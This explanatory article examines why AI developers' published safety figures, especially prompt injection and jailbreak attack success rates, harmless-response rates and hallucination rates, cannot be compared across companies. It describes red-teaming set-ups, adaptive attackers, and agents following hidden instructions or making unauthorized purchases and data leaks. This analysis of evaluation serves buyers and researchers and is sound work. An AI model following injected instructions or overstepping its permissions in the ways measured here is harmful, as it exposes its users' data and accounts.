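# Why AI developers' self-reported safety figures are hard to compare

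## What safety figures do AI developers publish, and when are two of them comparable?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document describing how it tested the model for safety and what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card, while Google and xAI call it a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities.

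The model card goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each model they release, listing its intended uses, test data and results for different groups of people. The paper proposed a standard form so that potential users could compare models before choosing one.

In principle, a model card describes the trained model and a system card describes the whole product around it (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, *Blueprints of Trust*, 2025). In practice, the title is a poor guide to the contents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous skills, much as a system card would. Google DeepMind puts its full test results in separate safety reports and uses the model card as a summary, so its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give only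 "essential information" on the model.

Most of the numbers in these documents are first-party, or self-reported, meaning that the company that made the model also ran the test and published the result. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. A third-party figure comes from someone else, though the distinction isn't always clear. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed how far the later Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR did the work unpaid, reached its own judgement and drafted the summary. Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved the final version, which Anthropic published in its own system card.

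### Four kinds of figure

The simplest safety figure is the share of harmful requests to which a model responds acceptably. Testers send the model the requests, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides which responses pass. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 this way with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and found that 94.67% of the responses did not help with the requested harm. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Anthropic also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them in the same set-up.

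Other figures measure resistance to attack. Attackers may write a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past the model's training to refuse, or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower attack success rate is better, but some tables instead give the share of attacks that fail, for which higher is better.

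A model can also misbehave without an attacker or a harmful request. To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra ordinary office tasks in realistic email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

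Finally, developers test for dangerous capabilities by measuring how much the model could help someone who wanted to do serious harm. A high score is worse for safety, even if it reflects a more capable model. Developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger protections once a model reaches them, so they often publish a judgment about whether it has, instead of a rate. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

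### How large and how uneven the record is

In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 model and system cards for the newsletter Free Systems (*Model cards...collect 'em all?*, 2026). The cards total roughly 476,000 words, or about 21,600 each, and would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Campsie and colleagues give a higher average, 30,700 words, for the system cards, presumably because the documents titled model cards are shorter.

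Differences in what the cards cover matter more than differences in length. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens, and some cards are mainly about the model's capabilities while others give much more room to safety tests or the decision to release. Campsie and colleagues also write that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. That seems a little harsh, because xAI's card for Grok 4.20 in April already had sections on misuse, loss of control and three areas of dangerous capability, but xAI's record is shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

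Developers also differ in when they publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not yet published a model card for it. Developers have no common format for what they disclose, whereas online platforms follow one when they file their content moderation decisions with the European Union.

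Even specialists find the volume hard to manage. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Four days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), in which he used twenty headings even after trying to leave out everything that looked as expected.

This matters more because many people read the cards to compare them. Businesses do this when buying AI products, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse these buyers. Regulators are increasingly interested too. Anthropic now also uses its procedures for assessing severe risks to comply with a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Researchers also make comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) presents eight companies'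 dangerous-capability tests side by side in a table.

AI developers themselves use comparisons to make decisions about their models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore placed Opus 5.5 at the same level as Mythos 5.1 and released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5.1.

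### Five conditions for a fair comparison

Two figures are comparable when a difference between them comes from the models and not from the way someone measured them. To see what this requires, it helps to write a safety rate as a fraction:

rate = x / n

where n is the number of trials and x is the number of trials that the grader puts in the category of interest, such as "harmless response" or "successful attack". A harmless response rate of 94.67% could be 9,467 harmless responses in 10,000 trials. Two such rates are comparable if they share five things:

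1. The same property: x counts the same kind of event in both.
2. The same test items: the n trials use the same prompts, attacks or tasks.
3. The same system: the answers come from the same set-up, either the model alone or the model with the same protections around it.
4. The same scoring rule: the grader applies the same standard when it decides which trials belong in x.
5. The same way of combining results: one trial is the same unit in both (one reply, one conversation, or one scenario with 15 attempts), and the testers average over languages and categories in the same way.

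The third condition is the easiest to check with published numbers. Developers add safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, on top of the behaviour it learned in training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A product may also give the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before anything the user types. Anthropic ran its harmful requests through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, with no system prompt, and through its own website, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the system prompt there. Neither set-up included the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

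| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven. It also changed the ranking. Fable 5.1 comes last of the four models on the API, but on claude.ai it is ahead of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and nearly level with Fable 5. Suppose two different companies had made Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and the first had published only its API figure and the second only its website figure. Opus 5 would look almost four percentage points safer, even though it is one point worse when both are measured on the website.

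OpenAI's office tasks show a similar effect. When the models worked without special instructions, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol was 15.4 percentage points, which reflects the models' own tendencies. OpenAI also tested both models with the policy that users get by default, which tells a model when to stop and ask for approval. The rates were then 3.0% and 8.0%, a gap of 5 points that is closer to what a customer would see.

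Classifiers can account for nearly all of a model's refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a third-party test of several variants of one model with different safeguards. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, an early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant without the classifiers that refused every request. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore means little unless the reader knows which variant the testers used.

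Safety figures depend on the test items, which developers seldom choose to estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main set of harmful conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Another company testing an identical model on an easier set would get lower error rates.

A test can favor one model even when every model gets the same prompts. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had written specifically to defeat GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were meant to break earlier models. This choice of prompts probably explains some of Astra's lead. Memorized attacks are unlikely to explain all of it, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had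 kept out of Astra's training.

The property and the scoring rule are harder to see from outside. Anthropic's harmless response rate and OpenAI's safe completion rate measure different things, despite their similar names. Anthropic checks whether a response helped with the requested harm, while OpenAI checks whether the response and any actions broke OpenAI's own policies, which differ from Anthropic's. Graders also vary in strictness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and it flagged many responses of this type for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would pass some of them, which would raise the rate without any change in the model.

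The way a developer combines test results can change a safety figure substantially. In its long test conversations, Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. In its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI counts the share of individual replies that are safe. Suppose a model has ten conversations of ten replies each and gives one bad reply in each of four conversations. It would score 96% by OpenAI's method, because 96 of 100 replies are safe, but 60% by Anthropic's, because only six of ten conversations succeed. Fable 5.1 scored 60% on the API in Anthropic's conversations about suicide and self-harm. That looks much worse than a score in the nineties by OpenAI's method, but the two could describe the same behaviour.

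That 60% and the comparable figure for Claude Mythos 5, 54%, meet all five conditions, but Anthropic gives each a margin of 14 points either way. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and we can infer almost nothing from it about which model is better.

Developers know about most of these problems and are careful when comparing a new model with their own earlier ones. OpenAI warns that scores from its previous cards are generally not directly comparable with its current ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It therefore prints new results for the older models next to those for the new one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary of the Astra card, compares Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier models. When Anthropic includes other developers' models in its card, it generally takes the figures from those developers' publications or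 from public leaderboards, and runs the test itself only in some cases. The cards are therefore most reliable for judging whether a company's new model is safer than its last one, and they offer much weaker evidence to a buyer choosing between two companies.

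## Why can two companies' prompt injection figures not be set side by side?

Prompt injection is a good test of these five conditions because several companies publish figures on it and customers have a practical reason to compare them. A successful attack can make an agent leak private data or take actions its user never asked for. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the news site VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures about this risk. The site found that there was no industry standard for measuring the risk and that no two of the disclosures matched.

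All the models in that comparison now have successors. Anthropic reported in July that the largest agentic safety gains in its next model, Claude Opus 5, were in resisting prompt injection, and OpenAI has published a card for GPT-5.6. The older figures are still worth examining because their differences are easy to see.

### What each company published

Anthropic gave the most detail. For the browser test in its Opus 4.8 card, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed injections for 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. When the model used thinking (writing out its reasoning before acting), 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

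OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one row of prompt injection results. OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998. OpenAI describes the test in two sentences and doesn't give the number of attacks or attempts.

Google published no prompt injection rate for Gemini 3. Its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" without a number. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives automated content safety results only as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is for prompt injection. The risk areas in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) are weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation,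 AI research and misalignment, not prompt injection. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Google on a "layered defense strategy" that includes classifiers and the removal of suspicious links.

Meta's figures describe a different kind of product. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents an open-source guardrail system that developers put around a model to catch attacks. Meta published it in April 2025, a year before the Anthropic and OpenAI cards. According to VentureBeat, the system cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the same two rates.

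| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | LlamaFirewall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | May 2026 | April 2026 | November 2025 | April 2025 |
| Tested | Model, with and without safeguards | Model; safeguards not stated | No published test | Guardrails around a model |
| Surface | Browser | Connectors | None | AgentDojo tasks |
| Attacks | Developed against Opus 4.7, then reused | Known attacks | None | Public benchmark |
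| Result | 31.5% of attempts succeed, 0.5% with safeguards | 0.963, higher is better | No figure | 17.6% succeed, 1.75% with guardrails |

If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7% of attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. GPT-5.5 looks more than eight times safer than Opus 4.8 if that rate is compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, and Opus 4.8 looks about seven times safer if it is compared with Anthropic's 0.5%, but the figures don't support either conclusion.

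### The surface and the attacker

A surface is the route by which outside material reaches an agent, such as a browser, a coding environment or a connected email account. Opus 4.8's results vary widely between surfaces. With thinking and without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, 7.14% in computer use (where the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface) and 31.5% in the browser. The spread was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that within 200 attempts, no attack succeeded in a coding environment but 78.6% succeeded on a graphical interface. The scenarios also differed between these tests, so the surface may not explain the entire gap.

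OpenAI's connector test has no exact counterpart in Anthropic's card. The nearest is probably a tool-use test by Gray Swan, which also hides its attacks in material that a tool returns to the model. In that test, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 9.6% of cases. That figure is more useful than the browser result to a buyer who wants an agent to read email.

The strength of the attacker matters at least as much. A fixed set of known attacks gets easier over time, because developers can train later models to resist them. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, argued that GPT-5.4's score of 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

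A stronger attacker can greatly raise the measured attack success rate, as Anthropic's coding test shows. The test uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. The standard version of Shade found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker against older Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, this attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 at least once in 57.5% of them. A company that had used only the standard version could have published a rate of zero for the same model.

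VentureBeat sharply contrasts OpenAI's known attacks with Anthropic's browser test, which it says used an attacker "that adapted in real time". That isn't quite right for Opus 4.8, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on its other models. Red-teamers working directly on Opus 4.8 might have found more weaknesses, so its 31.5% attack success rate could be too low. The improvement from Opus 4.7, where 40.0% of attempts succeeded, could also be partly because the attacks were developed against that model, as with the jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's test of Astra.

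Comparing Anthropic's browser figures across time has the same problem. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5% is much higher, but it comes from a test with stronger attacks and more complex websites, which Anthropic introduced because the old ones had stopped revealing differences between models. On Anthropic's previous automated browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero.

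### With or without safeguards

Anthropic's additional protections include probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Their effect depends heavily on the surface. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking.

| Surface | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 63-fold |
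| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4-fold |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 1.4-fold |

The browser has the worst of the three rates without safeguards and the best with them. Which rate applies to customers depends on how they get the model. Anthropic turns probes on by default in most of its agentic products, but VentureBeat warns that companies building their own agents through the API don't get the browser safeguards. For them, the 31.5% rate without safeguards is the more relevant starting point. OpenAI doesn't state which protections were active in its connector test, so GPT-5.5 customers can't make this distinction.

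Even a single test can mix the two kinds of set-up. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which red-teamers attacked models from several companies without knowing which was which. The Claude models had no extra protections, while the other companies' models ran in their normal production configuration, which may have included some. Opus 4.8 still did better than all comparable models from other companies. Any extra protections would presumably have helped the competitors, so the ranking seems fair, but the size of Claude's lead is hard to interpret.

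Meta's 1.75% depends on both the guardrails and the model they protect. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* quotes a developer of the system as saying that it works with any AI system, open or closed, that allows additional security mechanisms. A different model could therefore have a different rate both with and without the guardrails. There is also some doubt about which scanners were on, because VentureBeat attributes the reduction to two of LlamaFirewall's three and Vaughan attributes it to all of them.

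Guardrails also interfere with legitimate work. Vaughan reports that the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7% when LlamaFirewall was active, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. An attack success rate is hard to judge without a task completion rate, just as a harmless response rate is without a refusal rate.

### A small drop in a high score

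OpenAI prints the change from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5 without comment. On a scale where higher is better, a drop of 0.035 looks minor. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, though, successful attacks went from 0.2% to 3.7%:

(1 − 0.963) / (1 − 0.998) = 0.037 / 0.002 = 18.5

Attacks succeeded about eighteen times as often against the newer model. OpenAI rounds its figures to three decimal places, so the true ratio could be from about 15 to 25.

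The difference between GPT-5.4's score and GPT-5.5's is unlikely to be chance, unless the trials were mostly repeats of a few attacks. OpenAI gives no sample size, but if GPT-5.4's score of 0.998 is simply the share of attacks it resisted, there must have been at least 400 trials, because one failure in fewer would round to 0.997 or less. In 400 trials, the two scores would mean 1 successful attack against GPT-5.4 and about 15 against GPT-5.5. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.4 on this test, but whether it is better or worse than Claude remains open.

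### Counting attempts or scenarios

Anthropic's browser figure of 31.5% counts attempts. With 129 environments and ten attempts in each, there were up to 1,290 attempts, and 31.5% of 1,290 is about 406 successes. (The real total may be lower, because Anthropic counts only the injections that the model actually viewed.)

If those 406 successes were concentrated in the weakest environments, the attackers could have broken into as few as 41 of the 129 environments (32%). If the successes were spread out, the attackers could have broken into all 129 (100%). The per-attempt rate would be the same in both cases.

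Anthropic also reports the per-scenario rate, which was 62.8%, or 81 environments, without safeguards. The attackers therefore succeeded, on average, about five times out of ten in the environments where they succeeded at all. With safeguards, the per-scenario rate was 3.9%, or five environments. The safeguards reduced the per-scenario rate by a factor of 16 and the per-attempt rate by a factor of 63.

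The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. With thinking enabled and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 50.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Measured by scenario, the rates were 78.3% and 76.0%, so Opus 4.7 lost its large lead. Sonnet 4.6's small lead on this measure amounts to only three environments and may be noise.

The more useful unit depends on the threat. Per-attempt rates suit a company whose agents browse many websites and occasionally come across a hidden instruction. Per-scenario rates are more useful to someone who expects a determined attacker to keep attacking one process, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

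Anthropic's figures also depend on its decision to count only the injections an agent viewed. If an agent sees half of the injections planted for it and follows a third of those, the attack success rate is 33% of viewed injections but 17% of all planted injections. Anthropic's choice is sensible, because models take different routes through a website and a model shouldn't get credit for missing a page. Another company could just as reasonably count every planted injection.

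### Why attempt budgets can't be converted

A buyer might hope to get around differences in the number of attempts with some arithmetic. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an Anthropic chart that lets us check this formula. The chart shows Gray Swan's measurements of how often attackers succeeded against several models within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the formula is close at 10 attempts but badly wrong at 100.

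| Attempts (k) | Measured | Formula with p = 4.7% | If 37% of scenarios never give way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The last column assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but extra attempts don't help in the scenarios where none can succeed. This fits the measured results almost perfectly. It doesn't prove that the scenarios divide this way, since other mixtures would fit as well and would give different predictions for a thousand attempts.

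Attempts within a scenario are also correlated. Attackers reuse ideas, and a model that resists one attack will probably resist a similar one, so the tenth attempt adds less than the first. An adaptive attacker can have the opposite effect by learning from each failure. The formula's result can therefore be too high or too low, and one published rate isn't enough to tell by how much.

Rankings can also change with the number of attempts allowed. In Anthropic's coding test, with thinking and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% of the time against Opus 4.7, which makes Opus 4.7 look three times as robust. With 200 attempts, the rates were 57.5% for Opus 4.8 and 60.0% for Opus 4.7, a difference of one scenario out of 40. Both models faced the same attacker and scenarios, so the gap shrank only because the number of attempts changed.

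Results for attackers allowed many attempts often rest on very few scenarios, such as the 14 in the computer-use test. With 200 attempts per scenario and thinking enabled, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 50.0% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic explains that the increase came from one scenario, in which the attacker succeeded in 0 of 200 attempts without safeguards and 1 of 200 with them.

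A benchmark's name also doesn't identify which version a figure comes from. In its card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports results from two versions of Gray Swan's benchmark. One includes only instructions hidden in outside material, and the other adds jailbreaks and attacks typed directly by the user. All attack success rates were higher in the second version. The title of Anthropic's launch chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either version.

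### What a buyer can still conclude

Here too, comparisons within one company's table are the safest. Anthropic ran the same browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the safeguards work against such attacks. Customers of Anthropic's browser products have good reason to keep the safeguards on. OpenAI customers who depend on connectors have reason to ask about the decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 before upgrading.

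High rates are more informative than low ones. If red-teamers broke into 62.8% of environments, a buyer can be confident that the unprotected model is vulnerable. A low rate shows only that the attacks tried mostly failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's protections in place. This is a very good result, but it is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios of the same type, and it is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

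A buyer can also use a per-attempt rate to estimate expected harm. At 0.5%, an agent that reads 1,000 hidden instructions would follow about five on average. This holds even if the attempts are correlated, as long as real attacks resemble those in the test. Five may be acceptable if the agent can only summarize public pages, but far too many if it can make payments.

A buyer can't infer from the lack of a Google figure whether Gemini 3 is more or less robust than its competitors. The chart that Willison reproduces provides some outside evidence. In it, attackers succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 12.5% of single attempts and 92.0% of the time within a hundred attempts. Opus 4.5 did better at every number of attempts shown, which is reasonable evidence that it was more robust on that benchmark, even though one of Google's competitors published the result.

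VentureBeat advises buyers choosing between current products to ask each supplier for an attack success rate on the surface they plan to use, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. It also advises them to run their own test before deploying an agent. The test is probably more useful than the suppliers' answers, because a buyer who runs the same attacks on every candidate, in the intended set-up and with one scoring rule, can satisfy all five conditions for a fair comparison. Whichever product they choose, buyers can follow Willison's advice to design the application on the assumption that a motivated attacker will eventually find a way to trick the model. In practice, that means limiting the private data an agent can reach and requiring a person to approve its riskier actions.

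## How do definitions change a safety rate when the model stays the same?

A buyer who runs the same test on every product still has to decide what counts as a failure and what to divide the failures by. These choices can change a safety rate by a factor of 200 even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Failures are fairly easy to identify in prompt injection tests, because an agent usually either follows a hidden instruction or ignores it. People disagree much more about whether an answer is harmful, or whether an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted.

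### Harmful responses

OpenAI grades responses against its own policies to calculate its safe completion rate, while Anthropic looks only for help with a requested harm to calculate its harmless response rate. The two rates can therefore differ for the same chatbot. If the chatbot encourages a lonely user to depend on it, the response could lower OpenAI's rate because OpenAI's policies forbid this. Anthropic's test would probably miss it because the user hasn't requested anything harmful. Anthropic also disapproves of such responses. In its card for Opus 5, it counts it as an improvement that the model less often promises to be available unconditionally, but that judgment comes from a separate review of conversations and doesn't affect the rate.

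| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What fails | A response or action that OpenAI's policies disallow | A response that helps with the requested harm |
| Test items | Difficult conversations drawn from real use | Prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Over-refusal | Refusing harmless requests or adding needless caveats | Declining to engage with a harmless request |

In the sections that report these rates, neither company states whether a person, a program or an AI model did the grading.

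OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users it believes to be under 18. The same answer about extreme dieting could therefore count as safe for an adult but unsafe for a 15-year-old.

Graders also have to decide whether partial help counts as a failure. Anthropic recently introduced a test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and it counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request. Suppose a model refuses in 100 of the 160 conversations, helps partly in 40 and helps fully in 20. Its safety rate would be 62.5% under Anthropic's rule, but 87.5% if only full help counted as a failure.

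The number of successful jailbreaks can depend on the definition. Trajectory Labs, a testing company working for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that in one case the model had only identified and patched a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, and in all four a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

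The number of breaks is 11 if we count the testers' reports, four if we count the attacks that Fable 5.1 contributed to, and zero if we count the attacks it produced alone. Anthropic emphasizes the zero, which is defensible because the company expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Someone worried about attackers who combine several models might still prefer the count of four.

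A company's figure for an existing model can also change between cards. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai in July and 99.54% in September, so the reported failure rate fell from 1.49% to 0.46%. Fable 5 was level with Opus 5 in July but a full percentage point ahead in September.

Anthropic attributes such changes to "routine evaluation updates". But it can't have rerun every test with new prompts or a new grader, because Fable 5's API figure and Opus 5's website figure were identical in both cards. A change to Fable 5's system prompt on the website would also fit these figures. Whatever the cause, a reader who compared Fable 5's figure from the July card with another model's from the September card could rank the two models incorrectly.

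Over-refusal rates also depend on definitions. Anthropic counts only the prompts that a model declined to engage with, so Fable 5.1's rate of 0% on the API doesn't rule out answers that lecture the user or leave out the useful part. OpenAI also considers whether a model adds excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats, so it would probably find more over-refusal in the same answers.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (those useful for both attack and defence) more often than any other model in the test. It also refused malicious requests least often. A general willingness to help could explain both results, even though the first makes the model look better and the second worse.

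### Tests built from hard cases

OpenAI calls its main set of hard conversations the Production Benchmarks. It introduced them because models had begun to pass nearly all of its older tests, which therefore revealed little about further progress. The new tests are better for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. To see why, it helps to split ordinary conversations into two groups:

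ordinary failure rate = h × (failure rate on hard cases) + (1 − h) × (failure rate on other cases)

The benchmark estimates only how often the model fails on hard cases. Its failure rate in ordinary use also depends on the share of ordinary conversations that are as hard as those in the test. Suppose the model fails in 10% of hard conversations and never in others. If one ordinary conversation in 100 is hard, the model fails in one ordinary conversation in 1,000. If one in 100,000 is hard, it fails in one in a million. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so it shows only that the ordinary failure rate is probably lower than the score.

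Choosing test cases that earlier models failed, as OpenAI did with its jailbreak prompts, also makes new models look better by comparison. If an old and a new model each fail in 100 of the same million conversations, including 20 where both fail, they are equally safe. But on a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 80%. A test made from the new model's failures would reverse the result.

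The effect is surely milder in OpenAI's benchmarks, because OpenAI drew on the weaknesses of several models and didn't limit the test to complete failures. But the effect could still account for some of the improvement from one model to the next.

OpenAI's test of factual errors has the same limitation. The test uses conversations in which people had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and OpenAI warns that the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

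### False statements

With factual questions, even people who agree on which answers are wrong can get very different error rates. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes both wrong answers and questions it declined:

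hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

Two other measures are just as natural. One divides the wrong answers by all the questions, and the other divides them by the questions the model attempted. The example below uses two invented models given the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 700 | 400 |
| Wrong | 177 | 180 |
| Declined | 123 | 420 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 59.0% | 30.0% |
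| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 20.2% | 31.0% |

Model A gives 300 more right answers than Model B and three fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is almost twice as high. This is because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Model A answers 177 of 300 such questions wrongly (59%), while Model B answers 180 of 600 wrongly (30%) and declines the rest.

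The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose Model A learns the answers to 100 of the 123 questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It still gives 177 wrong answers but now declines only 23 questions. Its hallucination rate rises from 59.0% to 88.5%, even though its share of wrong answers among attempted questions falls from 20.2% to 18.1%.

The hallucination rate is still a sensible way to find out whether a model says when it doesn't know an answer, which matters to a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Someone who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong needs the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrongly. The share of all questions answered wrongly is more useful to a company that sends a model thousands of questions and has to deal with every mistake.

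Published hallucination rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures don't directly show which model gives the most wrong answers, because that also depends on how much each model knows:

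wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − share answered correctly)

Astra would give fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 if the number of questions it failed to answer correctly was at least 16% lower than Opus 5.5's. That difference is quite possible, so the ranking of the two models could easily reverse. To give fewer wrong answers than Carbon, Astra would have to fail on less than a fifth as many questions as Carbon. That seems unlikely for two leading models, so Astra probably gives more wrong answers than Carbon on this test.

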